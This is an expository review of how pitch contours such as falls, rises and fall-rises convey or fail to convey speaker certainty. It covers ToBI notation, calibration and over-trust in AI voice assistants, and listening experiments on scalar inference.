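# Pitch contours, spoken confidence and over-trust in AI voices

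## Pitch, confidence and how an AI system speaks

Prosody is the pitch, loudness, timing and voice quality of speech. People use it to judge how sure a speaker is, often without noticing. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT, counting dictation as well as spoken conversation. A synthetic voice has prosody whether or not anybody planned it, so it gives some impression of certainty, which may not match how likely the answer is to be right.

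Suppose a user asks when the dentist's appointment is and hears "It's on Tuesday". If the pitch falls on "Tuesday" and stays low, the matter sounds settled. If it rises to the end, the user may wonder whether the assistant is asking or telling. A fall followed by a small rise can suggest a reservation, such as "I think" or "but check the time". In *Intonation 1*, a set of lecture notes, Deterding explains that "today is Tuesday" is a statement with a fall and a question with a rise. He labels the fall "final", the rise "unfinished" and the fall-rise "uncertain". These labels work for teaching but are too simple for most other purposes. Hirschberg reports in *Pragmatics and Prosody* that most empirical studies conclude that a contour can convey different meanings in different contexts.

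### Measuring pitch

During a vowel, the vocal folds vibrate many times a second. The rate of vibration is the fundamental frequency, or F0, measured in hertz (Hz). Listeners hear it as pitch, although F0 and pitch are not exactly the same (MIT OpenCourseWare, *Overview and some basics*, 2006). There is no F0 when the folds are still, as in the "t" of "Tuesday", so a plotted F0 curve has gaps. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Adding to the inventory* (2006) includes a recording in which an "f" and a "k" break up a rising curve so that it looks like steps.

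Hertz are a poor unit for comparing speakers. A move from 200 to 252 Hz in a high voice and a move from 100 to 126 Hz in a low one are the same musical interval, though one spans 52 Hz and the other 26. Researchers therefore convert to semitones:

semitones = 12 · log2(f2 / f1)

For the high voice, 252/200 is 1.26, the base-2 logarithm of 1.26 is about 0.333, and twelve times that is 4 semitones. A fall gives a negative number, and a doubling of frequency gives 12, an octave. *Affective Prosody and Its Impact on the Neurology of Language* explains that women and children cannot be compared statistically with men without this conversion. Experimenters also use the conversion in reverse to make their recordings. In *Contextual F0 cues can outweigh talker F0 cues in fricative perception*, the researchers shifted a voice averaging 232 Hz by 4 semitones each way, to 293 Hz and 184 Hz. A rise of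 50 Hz means little without the starting frequency, because it is 7 semitones from 100 Hz but only about 3 from 250 Hz.

### Writing a contour down

English speakers accent some words in a phrase, making them more prominent than others, largely by moving the pitch on their stressed syllables. In *Transcribing Intonation*, Harrington calls the last of these the nuclear accented word and describes the tune from there to the end of the phrase as perhaps the most salient part of the contour.

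In "It's on Tuesday", the last accent is normally on "Tues-", so the whole pitch movement has to fit into one word. The movement can also stretch over many words. In "MARY said it's on Tuesday", with the only accent on "Mary", the pitch falls straight after the name and stays low for the rest of the sentence. A program that measured only the final syllable would find low, level pitch and miss the fall.

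The usual notation for American English is ToBI (Tones and Break Indices), which reduces the melody to high (H) and low (L) targets. A star ties a target to a stressed syllable, so H* is typically a peak and L* a trough. Two more targets follow the last accent. The one marked with a hyphen covers the stretch after the accent, and the one marked with a percent sign covers the end of the phrase. So L-L% goes low and ends low, H-H% goes high and ends high, and L-H% goes low and then rises. The table applies these to "Tuesday".

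| Contour | Notation | What the pitch does on "Tuesday" |
|---|---|---|
| Fall | H* L-L% | Peaks on "Tues-", then drops and stays down |
| Rise, as on a yes-no question | L* H-H% | Dips on "Tues-", then climbs steeply |
| Rise from a high start, found on statements | H* H-H% | Is already high on "Tues-" and climbs further |
| Fall-rise | H* L-H% | Peaks, drops, then turns up at the end |
| Fall-rise with a scooped accent | L*+H L-H% | Starts low on "Tues-", peaks late, drops, then turns up |

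The plus sign in L*+H joins two targets in one accent: the stressed syllable is low and the peak comes after it. Linguists have linked the contour containing this accent with both uncertainty and incredulity. The simpler H* L-H% is common in the middle of an utterance, and its final rise is smaller than that of H-H%. Harrington's example is "When I get to Sydney", said when the speaker has more to say. An assistant that reads out a list will produce this contour repeatedly without expressing any doubt about the items.

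ToBI records categories, so the same H-H% label can stand for a rise of 4 semitones or of 12. MIT OpenCourseWare explains that the system deliberately leaves out the slope of the pitch curve and the local tempo because numbers capture those better than symbols. Two recordings with identical labels can therefore differ in speed, loudness and steepness, any of which might make one of them sound surer. Even experienced labellers may also disagree about some stretches of speech, according to the same source.

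### Where a voice mode gets its tone

Engineers build voice modes in two main ways. In a cascade, a speech recogniser turns the user's speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud. The original ChatGPT Voice worked like this. The alternative is a single model that takes in and produces audio, as ChatGPT's later Advanced Voice Mode does. Both kinds stayed available in ChatGPT after newer voice modes arrived, though ADSLZone's *OpenAI lo confirma oficialmente* (2026) gives 11 December 2026 as the last day for two older voice modes. OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for developers, still recommends cascades to anyone who wants to inspect the text, run policy checks on it and generate speech only after an answer is approved.

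In a cascade, the synthesiser sets the tone after the words are final, and it receives only the text, such as "It's on Tuesday." That text is the same whether the language model gave "Tuesday" a probability of 0.99 or 0.55, so a short statement with a full stop will probably get a falling pitch either way. For the tone to follow the model's certainty, the synthesiser needs a hedge in the wording, a question mark, or, if it accepts them, separate instructions about delivery. Cascades also lose the tone of the user's speech. Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, say that such systems ignored cues such as tone and pacing, so a rising pitch that signals the user's doubt is lost at the first stage.

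A single model can set the pitch while it generates speech. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) surveys such models, which typically predict a sequence of tokens, discrete codes for short slices of sound, that a decoder turns into a waveform. Phonetic tokens mostly encode which speech sound comes next, while codec tokens, which come from audio compression, keep more of the acoustic detail. If a model produces only phonetic tokens, the decoder has to supply much of the melody. SpiRit-LM therefore mixes pitch and style tokens in with the phonetic ones, and pGSLM predicts pitch and duration tokens slightly after them. In these models the same computation produces the pitch contour and the words, so the model's uncertainty could in principle shape the contour. It may not, however, because a model trained to predict the next token learns which contours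 people tend to use on which sentences, and those need not be related to its own chance of being wrong.

The two designs are also less distinct than they look. Many single models generate text tokens along with the audio. This improves the factual and linguistic quality of the speech, because text models have learned from far more data. In Mini-Omni, the text finishes first and then guides the speech, a process Arora and colleagues compare to ordinary text-to-speech.

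GPT‑Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, uses a voice model that listens and speaks at the same time but passes questions that need search or longer reasoning to a second model, GPT‑5.5 at launch. Uberti and Malkani describe this as decoupling "talking" from deeper "thinking". OpenAI advises developers to put speaking behaviour in the voice model's prompt and business rules in the second model's. When the voice model passes on a question, it sets the tone for an answer it did not work out, so the second model's message has to include any doubt about the answer, much as in a cascade.

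### From accuracy to reliance

Tone is only one of several factors that affect whether a user goes to the dentist on the right day. The first is whether the answer is correct. The second is internal confidence, which is how strongly the model favors the answer. Researchers estimate it from the model's probabilities or by asking the same question many times. If six replies out of ten are "Tuesday" and four are "Thursday", internal confidence in Tuesday is about 60%. Stated confidence is the certainty that the words express, and vocal delivery is how the voice says them. Perceived confidence is how sure the listener thinks the speaker is. Reliance is what the listener then does, such as going on Tuesday without checking.

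Each link can fail even when the others work. A model working from last month's calendar may answer "Tuesday" ten times out of ten and be wrong. A model that is 60% confident may write "It's on Tuesday", so the doubt is lost before the text is spoken. Or the text may read "It's probably on Tuesday" and the synthesiser may make it sound certain. A voice can also mislead while working as designed. Harrington notes that statements ending in H-H% are common in Australian English, and a listener from elsewhere could easily take one for doubt. Finally, a listener may hear the doubt and still go on Tuesday because ringing the dentist to check is inconvenient.

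An overconfident model with a hesitant voice might leave listeners with roughly the right impression because the two errors offset each other. Making only the voice firmer would then do harm. This is also why a listening test with actors or synthetic voices cannot settle the whole question. It can show how a pitch contour affects listeners, but not whether a model was uncertain.

### Calibration

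Confidence is well calibrated when it matches accuracy: of all the claims made at 70% confidence, 70% are right. The standard summary of how far a speaker or a model departs from this is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

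ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total.

If a system gives ten answers, five at 80% confidence and five at 40%, and gets three right in each group, its accuracy is 60% in both. The gap between confidence and accuracy is then 20 percentage points in each group, and the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20. Average confidence and overall accuracy are both 60%, so comparing only the averages would miss the error. The ECE would be zero if the system got four right in the 80% group and two in the 40% group.

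A zero is not enough, however. A speaker who puts 60% on every one of the ten answers and gets six right also has an ECE of zero, and gives no hint about which answers to double-check. The spoken equivalent would be a voice that sounds mildly doubtful about everything. To be useful, confidence also has to be higher on the right answers than on the wrong ones. (Ten answers are far too few for a real measurement, since one lucky guess moves a group of five by 20 points.)

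The same formula works for perceived confidence if listeners give their judgements as percentages. It does not work with ratings on a seven-point scale, because 6 out of 7 does not mean an 86% chance of being right. Such ratings can show that one voice sounds surer than another, but not that either sounds too sure.

### Trust, reliance and over-trust

A trust rating is a listener's stated opinion of the speaker, such as that it seems competent or honest. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting the speaker's answer or changing one's own to match it. People may call a warm voice trustworthy but still check its answers, or dislike a voice but still follow its directions. OpenAI tests its voice models for "emotional reliance", a separate subject that concerns users' emotional dependence on an AI system.

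Over-trust means believing or relying on answers more than their accuracy warrants, so to measure it, researchers need to know both how accurate the answers are and how much the listener believes or relies on them. Belief can be compared directly with accuracy. If answers are right 70% of the time and the listener thinks they are right 90% of the time, the listener's belief is 20 percentage points too high.

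Reliance is harder to score because what counts as too much depends on what else the listener could have done, how serious a mistake would be, and how much effort checking would take. Suppose listeners hear 100 spoken answers, 70 of them right. With a neutral voice, they accept 56 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones. With a sure-sounding voice, they accept 63 right answers and 21 wrong ones, so 9 of the 16 additional acceptances are mistakes. That looks like over-trust if listeners could have looked up the answer in a few seconds. But if their only alternative was to guess among five weekdays, they would have done best to accept all 100 answers, since 70% of the answers were right and only 20% of guesses would be.

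## Theories of what falls, rises and fall-rises mean

Deterding's classroom labels for the three contours, "final", "unfinished" and "uncertain", are a simple theory of what the contours mean. Linguists have proposed fuller theories, mostly for English. They disagree about how much of the meaning belongs to the contour and how much the listener infers, and therefore about whether pitch alone could convey a degree of certainty. This section tests the theories on "It's on Tuesday" and a few examples that the theorists often use.

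### Meaning built from tones

In *The Meaning of Intonational Contours in the Interpretation of Discourse* (1990), Pierrehumbert and Hirschberg derive the meaning of a contour from the meanings of its tones. Each tone relates the phrase to mutual beliefs, the things that speaker and hearer come to take as shared while they talk.

The pitch accent concerns the accented word. With H*, the speaker offers the word as something to add to the shared beliefs. With L*, the speaker makes the word prominent but leaves it out of the claim. L* therefore suits yes-no questions such as "Do prunes have feet?", which draw attention to prunes and feet without asserting anything about them. The phrase accent, written with a hyphen, concerns the link to the neighbouring phrase. "Do you want apple juice or orange juice?" sounds like the full list of juices if "apple juice" ends in H-, and leaves room for others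 if it ends in L-. The boundary tone is written with a percent sign. Speakers use H%, but not L%, when they want the hearer to interpret the phrase in the light of something still to come, either the speaker's next sentence or the hearer's reply.

Accents that join a low tone to a following high one also relate the word to alternatives on a scale, which can be any ordering, such as sizes, dates or parts of a whole. Speakers use L+H* to commit to this item over the others, as in "It's even warm for December", said to someone who has just called it January. With L*+H, they relate the item to the scale without committing to it.

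Now take "It's on Tuesday" with the scooped fall-rise, L*+H L-H%.

1. The starred low tone makes "Tuesday" prominent but does not add it to the shared beliefs.
2. The high tone joined to it brings in a scale, here perhaps the days of the week.
3. L- separates the phrase from whatever comes next.
4. H% signals that something still to come bears on it.

The speaker is presenting Tuesday as one candidate among several, not as settled, and there is more to hear. If the accent is H* instead, the speaker does put Tuesday forward as settled, but with more to follow, as with an item in a list. If L% also replaces H%, the result is the plain fall, H* L-L%, which means that Tuesday is settled and the listener need not wait for more.

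Pierrehumbert and Hirschberg deliberately left the speaker's certainty out of the four steps. They insist that the falling contour does not mean "the speaker believes this", although hearers may infer belief from the tones and the context together. In one of their examples, a waiter asks who ordered the veal, and a diner answers "I'm having beef" with L*+H L-H%, and means it. In another, a waiter serves roast beef to a vegetarian, who says "I'm having beef" with the same contour but does not believe it. Since the contour fits both scenes, it cannot stand for belief or for disbelief. The plain fall raises a similar problem, because English speakers use it both on statements and on questions with "who" or "where", which do not state an answer.

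The tone-by-tone reading has trouble with the diner who really is having beef, though. It implies that he keeps "beef" out of the shared beliefs, yet he is plainly telling the waiter what he ordered. Goodhue, in *Everything that rises must converge*, counts the fall-rise among the contours with which speakers commit themselves to what they say. The tone-by-tone reading is also difficult to test, because the tones have such general meanings that it is hard to think of an example that would refute them. Westera, Goodhue and Gussenhoven argue in *Meanings of Tones and Tunes* that theories this broad will make few precise predictions until someone explains in detail how listeners get from a general meaning to a particular speaker's intention.

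### What a fall-rise leaves open

Ward and Hirschberg's 1985 account was narrower and covered only L*+H L-H%. In their view, as Pierrehumbert and Hirschberg report it, a speaker who uses this contour is uncertain about a scale. The speaker may be unsure whether a scale applies at all, as when someone asked "Did you take out the garbage?" answers "Sort of", unsure whether taking out the garbage comes in degrees. The speaker may be unsure which scale applies, as when someone told that Alan is a klutz replies "He's a good badminton player", unsure whether badminton is a measure of clumsiness. Or the speaker may be unsure whether a value on the scale is the right one to offer. One can read another of their examples this way, where someone asked "Do you speak Spanish?" answers "I speak Ladino". The speaker may wonder whether Ladino, a language descended from medieval Spanish, is close enough to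 count.

The badminton player's friend and the Ladino speaker are both sure of the facts. Suppose a user asks "Is my appointment early in the week?" and the assistant answers "It's on Tuesday" with a fall-rise. The calendar entry may be clear, while it remains uncertain whether Tuesday counts as early. If the assistant could not determine whether the appointment was on Tuesday or Thursday, the uncertainty would be about the fact itself, unlike in the case of the Ladino speaker, who knows which language she speaks.

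Uncertainty was too narrow a meaning even for this one contour. The person who asked about the garbage can also repeat "Sort of" with the same tones, to express incredulity that anyone could half do it. In 1986 Ward and Hirschberg proposed a broader meaning that covers both uncertainty and incredulity, the speaker's lack of commitment to the scale or the value. A pilot study suggested that pitch range and tempo distinguish the two uses. *Intonation and Propositional Attitude* links the contour to speakers' beliefs about whether things evoked in the conversation are appropriate. Pierrehumbert and Hirschberg suspected that the L*+H accent alone conveyed the doubt, because the doubt seemed to remain when they changed the tones after it.

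Ladd, in *The Structure of Intonational Meaning* (1980), explained the fall-rise without appealing to uncertainty. He argued that it means "focus within a given set": the speaker picks out one member of a set that the context supplies. If someone asked "Did you feed the animals?" answers "I fed the cat" with a fall-rise, the listener infers that the dog has not been fed. This single meaning explains uses that seem opposed, such as politeness and disagreement. When a man asked about his VW replies "I've got an Opel", the fall-rise makes the reply polite because it relates the Opel to the German or foreign cars that the question brought up. With a fall, he would simply be saying no. When someone hears that Harry is the biggest fool in New York State and replies "In Ithaca, maybe", the fall-rise makes the reply a disagreement because Ithaca is only part of the state.

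A suitable set is easy to find, which weakens the proposal. Ladd himself shows that "A stove, maybe" is a sensible reply to the idea of getting a dog if the people talking are on a tight budget. But the account does rule out the fall-rise in some replies. "I bought a couple of them", in reply to "I see you bought one of their books", takes a fall, because "a couple" is not a part of "one".

Later accounts are stricter about the alternatives. In *English rise-fall-rise*, Constant (2012) rejects Ward and Hirschberg's analysis and treats the contour as a quantifier over the alternatives that a speaker might assert. Roughly, the contour marks the remaining alternatives as ones the speaker cannot claim. Göbel and Ronai (2024) compare this with a proposal by Wagner and colleagues, in which the speaker asserts something but considers it an incomplete answer. Both proposals fit a speaker who does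 not know whether the remaining alternatives are true. Constant's also fits a speaker who knows they are false, so it explains why "I fed the cat" can continue "but not the dog", which leaves nothing unanswered.

The cat example is hard to explain with any theory based on uncertainty, because the person who fed the cat knows exactly which animals have eaten. Ward and Hirschberg would have to say the speaker doubts whether feeding the cat is good enough. Similarly, an assistant that says "The DENTIST is on Tuesday" with a fall-rise may mean only that the optician is on another day. In all the accounts, the speaker stops short of saying something, but the reason may be ignorance, tact, or that the rest of the answer is no. Most of the accounts concern the scooped fall-rise or do not separate the versions. *Structured Variation in Intonational Form and Interpretation in American English* (Sostarics,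 2025) offers some support for treating the versions together, since three fall-rises with different accents all made listeners more likely to infer that a stronger statement was false.

### Statements that rise

Speakers often use a rising declarative as a question. When they use one to ask whether the statement is true, the situation has to provide some evidence that it is. Someone in a windowless office can say "It's raining?" when a colleague comes in with a wet umbrella. If the colleague shows no sign of the weather, the speaker has to ask "Is it raining?" instead.

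With other rising statements, the speaker is not asking whether the statement is true. In a recurring example in this literature, the linguist Mark Liberman walks up to a receptionist, unsure whether he has come to the right place, and says "My name is Mark Liberman?" On Pierrehumbert and Hirschberg's analysis, he uses H* to add his name to the shared beliefs and H-H% to ask about its relevance, as if he had gone on "and are you expecting me?" They remark that with L* H-H% he would seem to have amnesia. *A Formal Semantics of the Final Rise* discusses a similar answer, "I'm from Skokie", from someone who does not know whether the listener has heard of the place.

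What a speaker asks with a rise therefore depends on what could still be wrong with the answer. The philosopher Paul Grice held that people in conversation expect one another to be truthful, informative enough, clear and relevant. Westera and colleagues set out Westera's theory that a rise can suspend any of these four expectations. The table gives their examples and applies each doubt to an assistant that says "It's on Tuesday?"

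| What the speaker leaves open | Example | The same doubt about "It's on Tuesday?" |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | "It's raining?", to someone with an umbrella | Is Tuesday right? |
| Sufficiency | "My name is Mark Liberman?", to a receptionist | Do you need the time as well? |
| Clarity | "A black coffee?", from an English tourist in a French café | Did you catch that? |
| Relevance | "He's attractive?", when asked about a new neighbour | Is that the appointment you meant? |

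Only the first row has anything to do with the chance that the answer is wrong.

Linguists disagree about whether these meanings belong to one kind of rise or two. Jeong (2017), in *Intonation and Sentence Type Conventions*, argues for two. A steep rise, L* H-H%, turns the statement into a kind of question and leaves the speaker uncommitted. A shallow rise, H* H-H%, commits the speaker just as a fall would, and adds an offer to discuss the matter further. A tour guide who says "My name is Wendy?" with a shallow rise gets the reply "Oh, hi Wendy". An actor who says it with a steep rise, to check her part with the stage director, gets "Yes, we changed it from Molly". In Jeong's (2018) formal account, the two rises change different parts of a conversational scoreboard, a running record of what has come up and who has committed to what. However, Jeong also found that listeners who took a rising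 statement as an assertion still rated the speaker as less certain than one who used a fall. A shallow rise may therefore make a speaker sound less confident even when, in theory, it commits them fully.

Goodhue argues that there is a single rise with a single meaning, which is that the speaker does not commit to some proposition that would help settle the question at hand. By default, that proposition is the sentence itself. If this makes no sense in the context, the listener looks for another. Goodhue applies this to "She's nine?" in two settings. In a card shop, a man says it to his friend to confirm that the friend's friend has a daughter who has just turned nine. The friend knows better than he does, so the friend can take the girl's age to be what is in doubt and should answer yes or no. At a music school, a teacher warns a father that some age groups are full and asks how old his daughter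 is. He answers, "She's nine?" He knows her age, so the doubt must be about something else, most likely whether there is still room for nine-year-olds.

The exact condition is that the sentence, p, and the uncommitted proposition, q, both belong to a set of propositions that together answer the question under discussion but do not answer it without q. At the music school, the question is whether the girl can study the tuba. "She is nine" (p) and "there is room for nine-year-olds" (q) answer it together, but p alone does not. In the card shop, p and q are the same proposition.

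Goodhue argues against two distinct rises by pointing out that shallow rises also sound natural on real questions. For example, a father at breakfast hears talking upstairs, and when his daughters come back down he says "Mom's up?" with a slight rise. He is fairly sure she is, but only his daughters have been upstairs. In Jeong's experiments, too, listeners chose between question and assertion at about chance for the shallowest rise. Goodhue suggests three other possible explanations for why they heard steeper rises as questions: surprise may raise the ending, incredulous questions may have their own contour, or the ending may get higher as the speaker gets less certain. The last suggestion comes closest in this debate to a pitch scale for confidence, but he does not choose among the three.

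Sostarics found that the pitch at the end was the strongest cue to whether a speaker was asking or asserting, and that the accent mattered little. This is evidence against distinguishing rises by whether their accent is L* or H*, but it is consistent with either one flexible rise or two overlapping ones. Goodhue relies partly on linguists' own judgements and calls for recordings of many speakers in controlled situations. Both sides agree that the meaning of a rise depends a great deal on who is in a position to know, which is more useful for judging confidence from a voice than the number of rises. Jeong's listeners, for example, interpreted "I'm from Yemen?" and "You're from Yemen?" very differently.

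Goodhue thinks uptalk, the habit of ending statements with a rise, probably belongs with the assertive uses. Speakers can use it to be polite or to check that the listener is following, as with the tour guide. The speaker's status also matters. Lai (2014) describes a study of a sorority in which senior members used rises to take and hold the floor, while rises in uninitiated members' stories sounded uncertain. She also cites a comparison of conversations in which the socially dominant person produced the rises, but that study did not separate out questions, and an academic supervisor may simply ask more of them. In *What do you mean, you're uncertain?* (2010), she concluded from listening experiments that a rise marks the current question as unresolved and does not mark the speaker as lacking credibility.

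### Why high pitch suggests doubt

Even if a rise does not mean uncertainty, people readily hear it that way. The linguist Carlos Gussenhoven looks for the reason in how bodies produce voices. He proposes three biological codes, associations that speakers can use even when the bodily cause is absent.

The Frequency Code, which comes from the phonetician John Ohala, is based on the size of the vocal folds. Larger folds vibrate more slowly, so low pitch suggests a big speaker and, by extension, authority, aggression or confidence. High pitch suggests a small speaker and, by extension, friendliness, submission or uncertainty. The Effort Code is based on how much effort people put into speaking. When they put in more, they articulate more precisely and move their pitch more widely, so wide movements suggest that the matter is important or that the speaker is surprised or agitated. The Production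 Code, also known as the Respiratory Code, is based on air pressure, which is higher at the start of a phrase than at its end, and pitch tends to fall with it. A high beginning therefore suggests a new topic, a low ending suggests that the topic is finished, and a high ending suggests that it continues.

Two of the codes thus apply to the same final rise. "Tuesday" may end high because the speaker is unsure (Frequency) or because the speaker has not finished (Production), and the end of the contour may not show which. Together, the two codes explain the overlap between doubtful answers and list items better than any single meaning for H% does. However, a theorist who can choose between two codes can explain almost any rise after the fact.

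In *The Pragmatics of Intonational Meaning* (2002), Hirschberg finds it unclear how experience of the body turns into assumptions about what a speaker means, and she uses Grice's theory to explain it. "George has three children" normally suggests that he has exactly three, but a speaker can add "in fact, he has five" without contradiction. Listeners infer "exactly three" because they expect people to say as much as is relevant, and the addition cancels that inference. Hirschberg proposes that pitch works the same way, through a shared norm she calls the Maxim of Pitch: "Let your pitch rise to convey uncertainty and fall to convey certainty."

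People can follow a norm, ignore it or break it openly for effect. A professor who says "Are we disturbing you, Mr. Smith?" to a student asleep in class is not uncertain. In an old Russian émigré joke, a staunch Bolshevik has to confess in public and reads out "I was wrong? And Stalin was right? I should apologize?" All three theories can explain his intonation without assuming that he is wondering whether Stalin was right, so the joke can't be used to choose between them. On Hirschberg's theory, he openly breaks the maxim for effect. On Pierrehumbert and Hirschberg's, he uses L* accents to draw attention to each claim without making it. On Goodhue's, he refuses to commit to what he is reading.

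Of these theories, the Maxim of Pitch comes closest to linking contour directly to confidence, but it concerns the confidence a speaker *wishes* to convey. It covers rises and falls but not the fall-rise, and it does not specify in advance which situations cancel the inference. Hirschberg offered her maxims as suggestions and wanted someone to test the claim behind them.

### Predictions for a speaking machine

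In these theories, a contour shows how an answer fits into the conversation: whether it is complete, whether it is one of several candidates, and whether it needs a response. None of them has a contour that means "60% likely". Listeners have to infer a probability from the contour, the words, the question and their idea of who knows what.

The last of these makes a rise risky for an assistant. Suppose a model is 60% confident that an appointment is on Tuesday, and its voice says "It's on Tuesday?" A user who half remembers making the appointment may hear a request for confirmation, as in the card shop. A user who assumes the assistant has just read the calendar is in the music teacher's position and treats the assistant as the authority on the date. To that user the rise seems to ask about something else, perhaps whether to set a reminder, so the user who most needs to hear the doubt misses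 it.

According to Westera and colleagues, theorists disagree over whether a fall means the opposite of a rise or nothing at all. Goodhue treats it as a meaningless default and infers commitment from the absence of a rise, since a speaker who did not want to commit should have used one. This inference assumes that the speaker chose between the two. A synthesiser that puts a fall at every full stop makes no such choice, so its fall is no evidence of commitment, but a user who listens to it as they would to a person would still infer commitment.

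If pitch can convey degrees of confidence, it probably does so through gradual adjustments rather than the choice between a fall, a rise and a fall-rise. Westera and colleagues distinguish such categories from gradual adjustments, like raising overall pitch, whose meaning grows with their size. Goodhue suggests, as one possibility, that the height of a final rise works this way.

These theories rest mainly on English, and much of the evidence is American. Even in English, the familiar patterns are tendencies. Hedberg, Sosa and Gorgulu (2014) found a rise on 371 of 410 yes-no questions in American recordings, or about nine in ten. Other languages depart further from these patterns. Westera and colleagues report that the Limburgish dialect of Hasselt, in Belgium, has a single contour for statements and questions, and that speakers mark questions by raising their pitch or widening its range.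 Westera and colleagues also describe a French contour that peaks on the last full syllable and then drops. In the analysis they cite, this contour implies that the question has several possible answers. Some theorists say something similar about the English fall-rise, but the French contour ends low. The biological codes should apply most widely across languages because they depend on anatomy, but Hirschberg acknowledges that some languages have falling questions and rising statements.

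## Experiments on contours: implied doubt, open questions and irony

Linguists based most of these theories on short invented dialogues and their own judgments of what each reply meant. Experimenters can check those judgments with listeners who have no stake in the theories. They keep the words the same, change the contour and ask what the speaker meant.

The fall-rise suits this method because theories disagree about what it does. Suppose someone asks whether the winner of a contest was ecstatic and hears "She was happy". If the fall-rise leaves the stronger word open, as Ward and Hirschberg's theory and Wagner's both imply, listeners should conclude less often that she was not ecstatic. If it only calls the stronger word to mind, they may draw that conclusion more often. Ronai and Göbel (2024), in *Watch your tune! On the role of intonation for scalar diversity*, set out these predictions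 and add that Constant's account fits either result.

### Fall-rises and the stronger word

The conclusion that the winner was not ecstatic is a scalar inference, reached by the same reasoning that turns "three children" into "exactly three".

de Marneffe and Tonhauser (2016), in *Inferring meaning from indirect answers to polar questions*, tested how the contour affects this inference. Their listeners heard two friends, Mike and Julie, catching up over coffee. Mike asks "Is your sister beautiful?" and Julie answers "She's attractive", either with a plain fall (H* L-L%) or with the scooped fall-rise (L*+H L-H%). The listeners then rated whether Julie meant that her sister was beautiful, from 1 ("definitely no") to 7 ("definitely yes").

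Other volunteers first judged 30 pairs of adjectives. A pair such as "attractive" and "beautiful" passed if most of them accepted "attractive, even beautiful" but not "beautiful, even attractive", and if they found "beautiful, but not attractive" contradictory but not "attractive, but not beautiful". Nineteen pairs passed, and the experiment used 16 of them. No listener heard the same pair twice, so nobody could compare the two versions of a reply.

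The 57 listeners gave an average rating of 5.04 after a fall and 4.77 after a fall-rise. The difference is statistically reliable but only about a quarter of a point, and both averages are close to 5, which meant "perhaps yes". So Julie's fall-rise made listeners slightly more inclined to think that her sister was not beautiful, but most still took her to mean yes.

Ronai and Göbel used 60 scales, including "some" and "all" and many adjectives. In one experiment, people saw a dialogue on a screen, heard a recorded question from a woman called Emma, and spoke the reply however they liked. They then judged whether Emma would conclude that the stronger word did not apply. In the other experiment, people only listened to the dialogues, and the experimenters chose the contour. The table shows how often people drew this inference when the question contained the stronger word.

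| Experiment | People | Inference after a fall | Inference after a fall-rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Marneffe and Tonhauser, ratings of 1 to 3 counted as an inference | 57 | 13% | 20% |
| Ronai and Göbel, speaking the reply | 37 | 45.3% | 70% |
| Ronai and Göbel, listening to the reply | 73 | 54.5% | 62.5% |

The rows can't be compared with one another because the questions differed. Within each row, the fall-rise goes with more inferences, which counts against the theories that predicted fewer. *On the meaning of intonational contours* (Göbel and Ronai, 2023) reports the same two experiments with the same participants, so it adds no independent support.

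The gap of almost 25 points in the speaking experiment is probably misleading. Someone who has already decided that the winner was merely happy may choose a fall-rise for that reason, so the contour could be a result of the inference rather than its cause. The choice of words could also matter, since people produced the fall-rise more often on scales that had led to more inferences in an earlier written study (a correlation of 0.45). Ronai and Göbel also had to exclude 21 people who spoke almost every reply with the same falling contours. The listening experiment avoids these problems, so its difference of 8 points is the better estimate of the contour's effect on listeners.

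The speaking experiment is more useful for showing where people put a fall-rise. They used it almost only when Emma's question contained the stronger word, and more than twice as often on positive scales as on negative ones. This fits Göbel and Wagner's theory that a fall-rise points to something higher on a scale. With a fall-rise, "We had a cocktail" sounds natural as a reply to someone complaining that a bike ride was terrible, but "We had an accident" sounds odd as a reply to someone saying it was great. Answering "Is the wallpaper hideous?" with "It is ugly" and a fall-rise is odd in the same way. If the contour simply meant doubt, it should work equally well with good and bad news.

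### Doubt or a hint?

These results do not settle what listeners heard in the fall-rise. "She was happy" has at least three readings when the question was whether she was ecstatic:

- Yes, she was, with "happy" as a loose synonym.
- She was happy but not ecstatic.
- She was happy, and the speaker does not know about ecstatic.

Neither team let its listeners choose among all three readings, which are "yes", "no" and "I'd rather not say". A low rating of Julie's reply could therefore mean either that her sister is not beautiful or that Julie would rather not say. Buccola and Goodhue argue that a fall is compatible with "yes" and "no", and a fall-rise with "no" and "I'd rather not say". If so, the fall-rise could increase the number of "not ecstatic" answers just by ruling out "yes". Ronai and Göbel reply that this might explain the results of their speaking experiment but not those of their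 listening experiment. It is hard to see why it would not explain both, since a listener can hear a fall as "yes" just as easily as a speaker can mean it that way. The ratings in de Marneffe and Tonhauser's experiment suggest that many listeners did hear it that way.

Buccola and Goodhue included doubt as an explicit answer choice. A speaker answers the question "Did all of the guests eat dinner?" with "Some of them ate dinner", and the listener chooses between two interpretations: the speaker thinks that not all of them did, or the speaker isn't sure. Listeners who heard one contour at a time overwhelmingly chose "not all", with no significant difference between the fall and the fall-rise. When people heard both versions and had to match them with the two interpretations, they tended to pair the fall with "not all" and the fall-rise with "isn't sure".

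The matching task shows that people can associate the fall-rise with doubt when they hear it next to a fall. Ronai and Göbel suggest another explanation, that participants knew a fall did not suit "isn't sure" and so matched that meaning to the only other contour. The choice of words also complicates the results. The inference from "some" to "not all" is stronger than the inference for almost any other word pair, and in Ronai and Göbel's listening experiment this item went against the average, with inferences dropping from about 89% after a fall to 73% after a fall-rise. One item out of 60 is too little for a statistical test, but the result agrees with Buccola and Goodhue. In *Intonation, and scalar and ignorance inferences*, a talk on the conflicting results, Goodhue (2024) treats the question as open and discusses further experiments.

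In a companion experiment by de Marneffe and Tonhauser, some listeners heard Julie talk about her own life, and others heard her talk about friends whom she knew of only through phone calls. The two groups did not answer differently. This is slight evidence that listeners were not thinking about Julie's knowledge, since a person is more likely to be ignorant about somebody else's hike than about her own.

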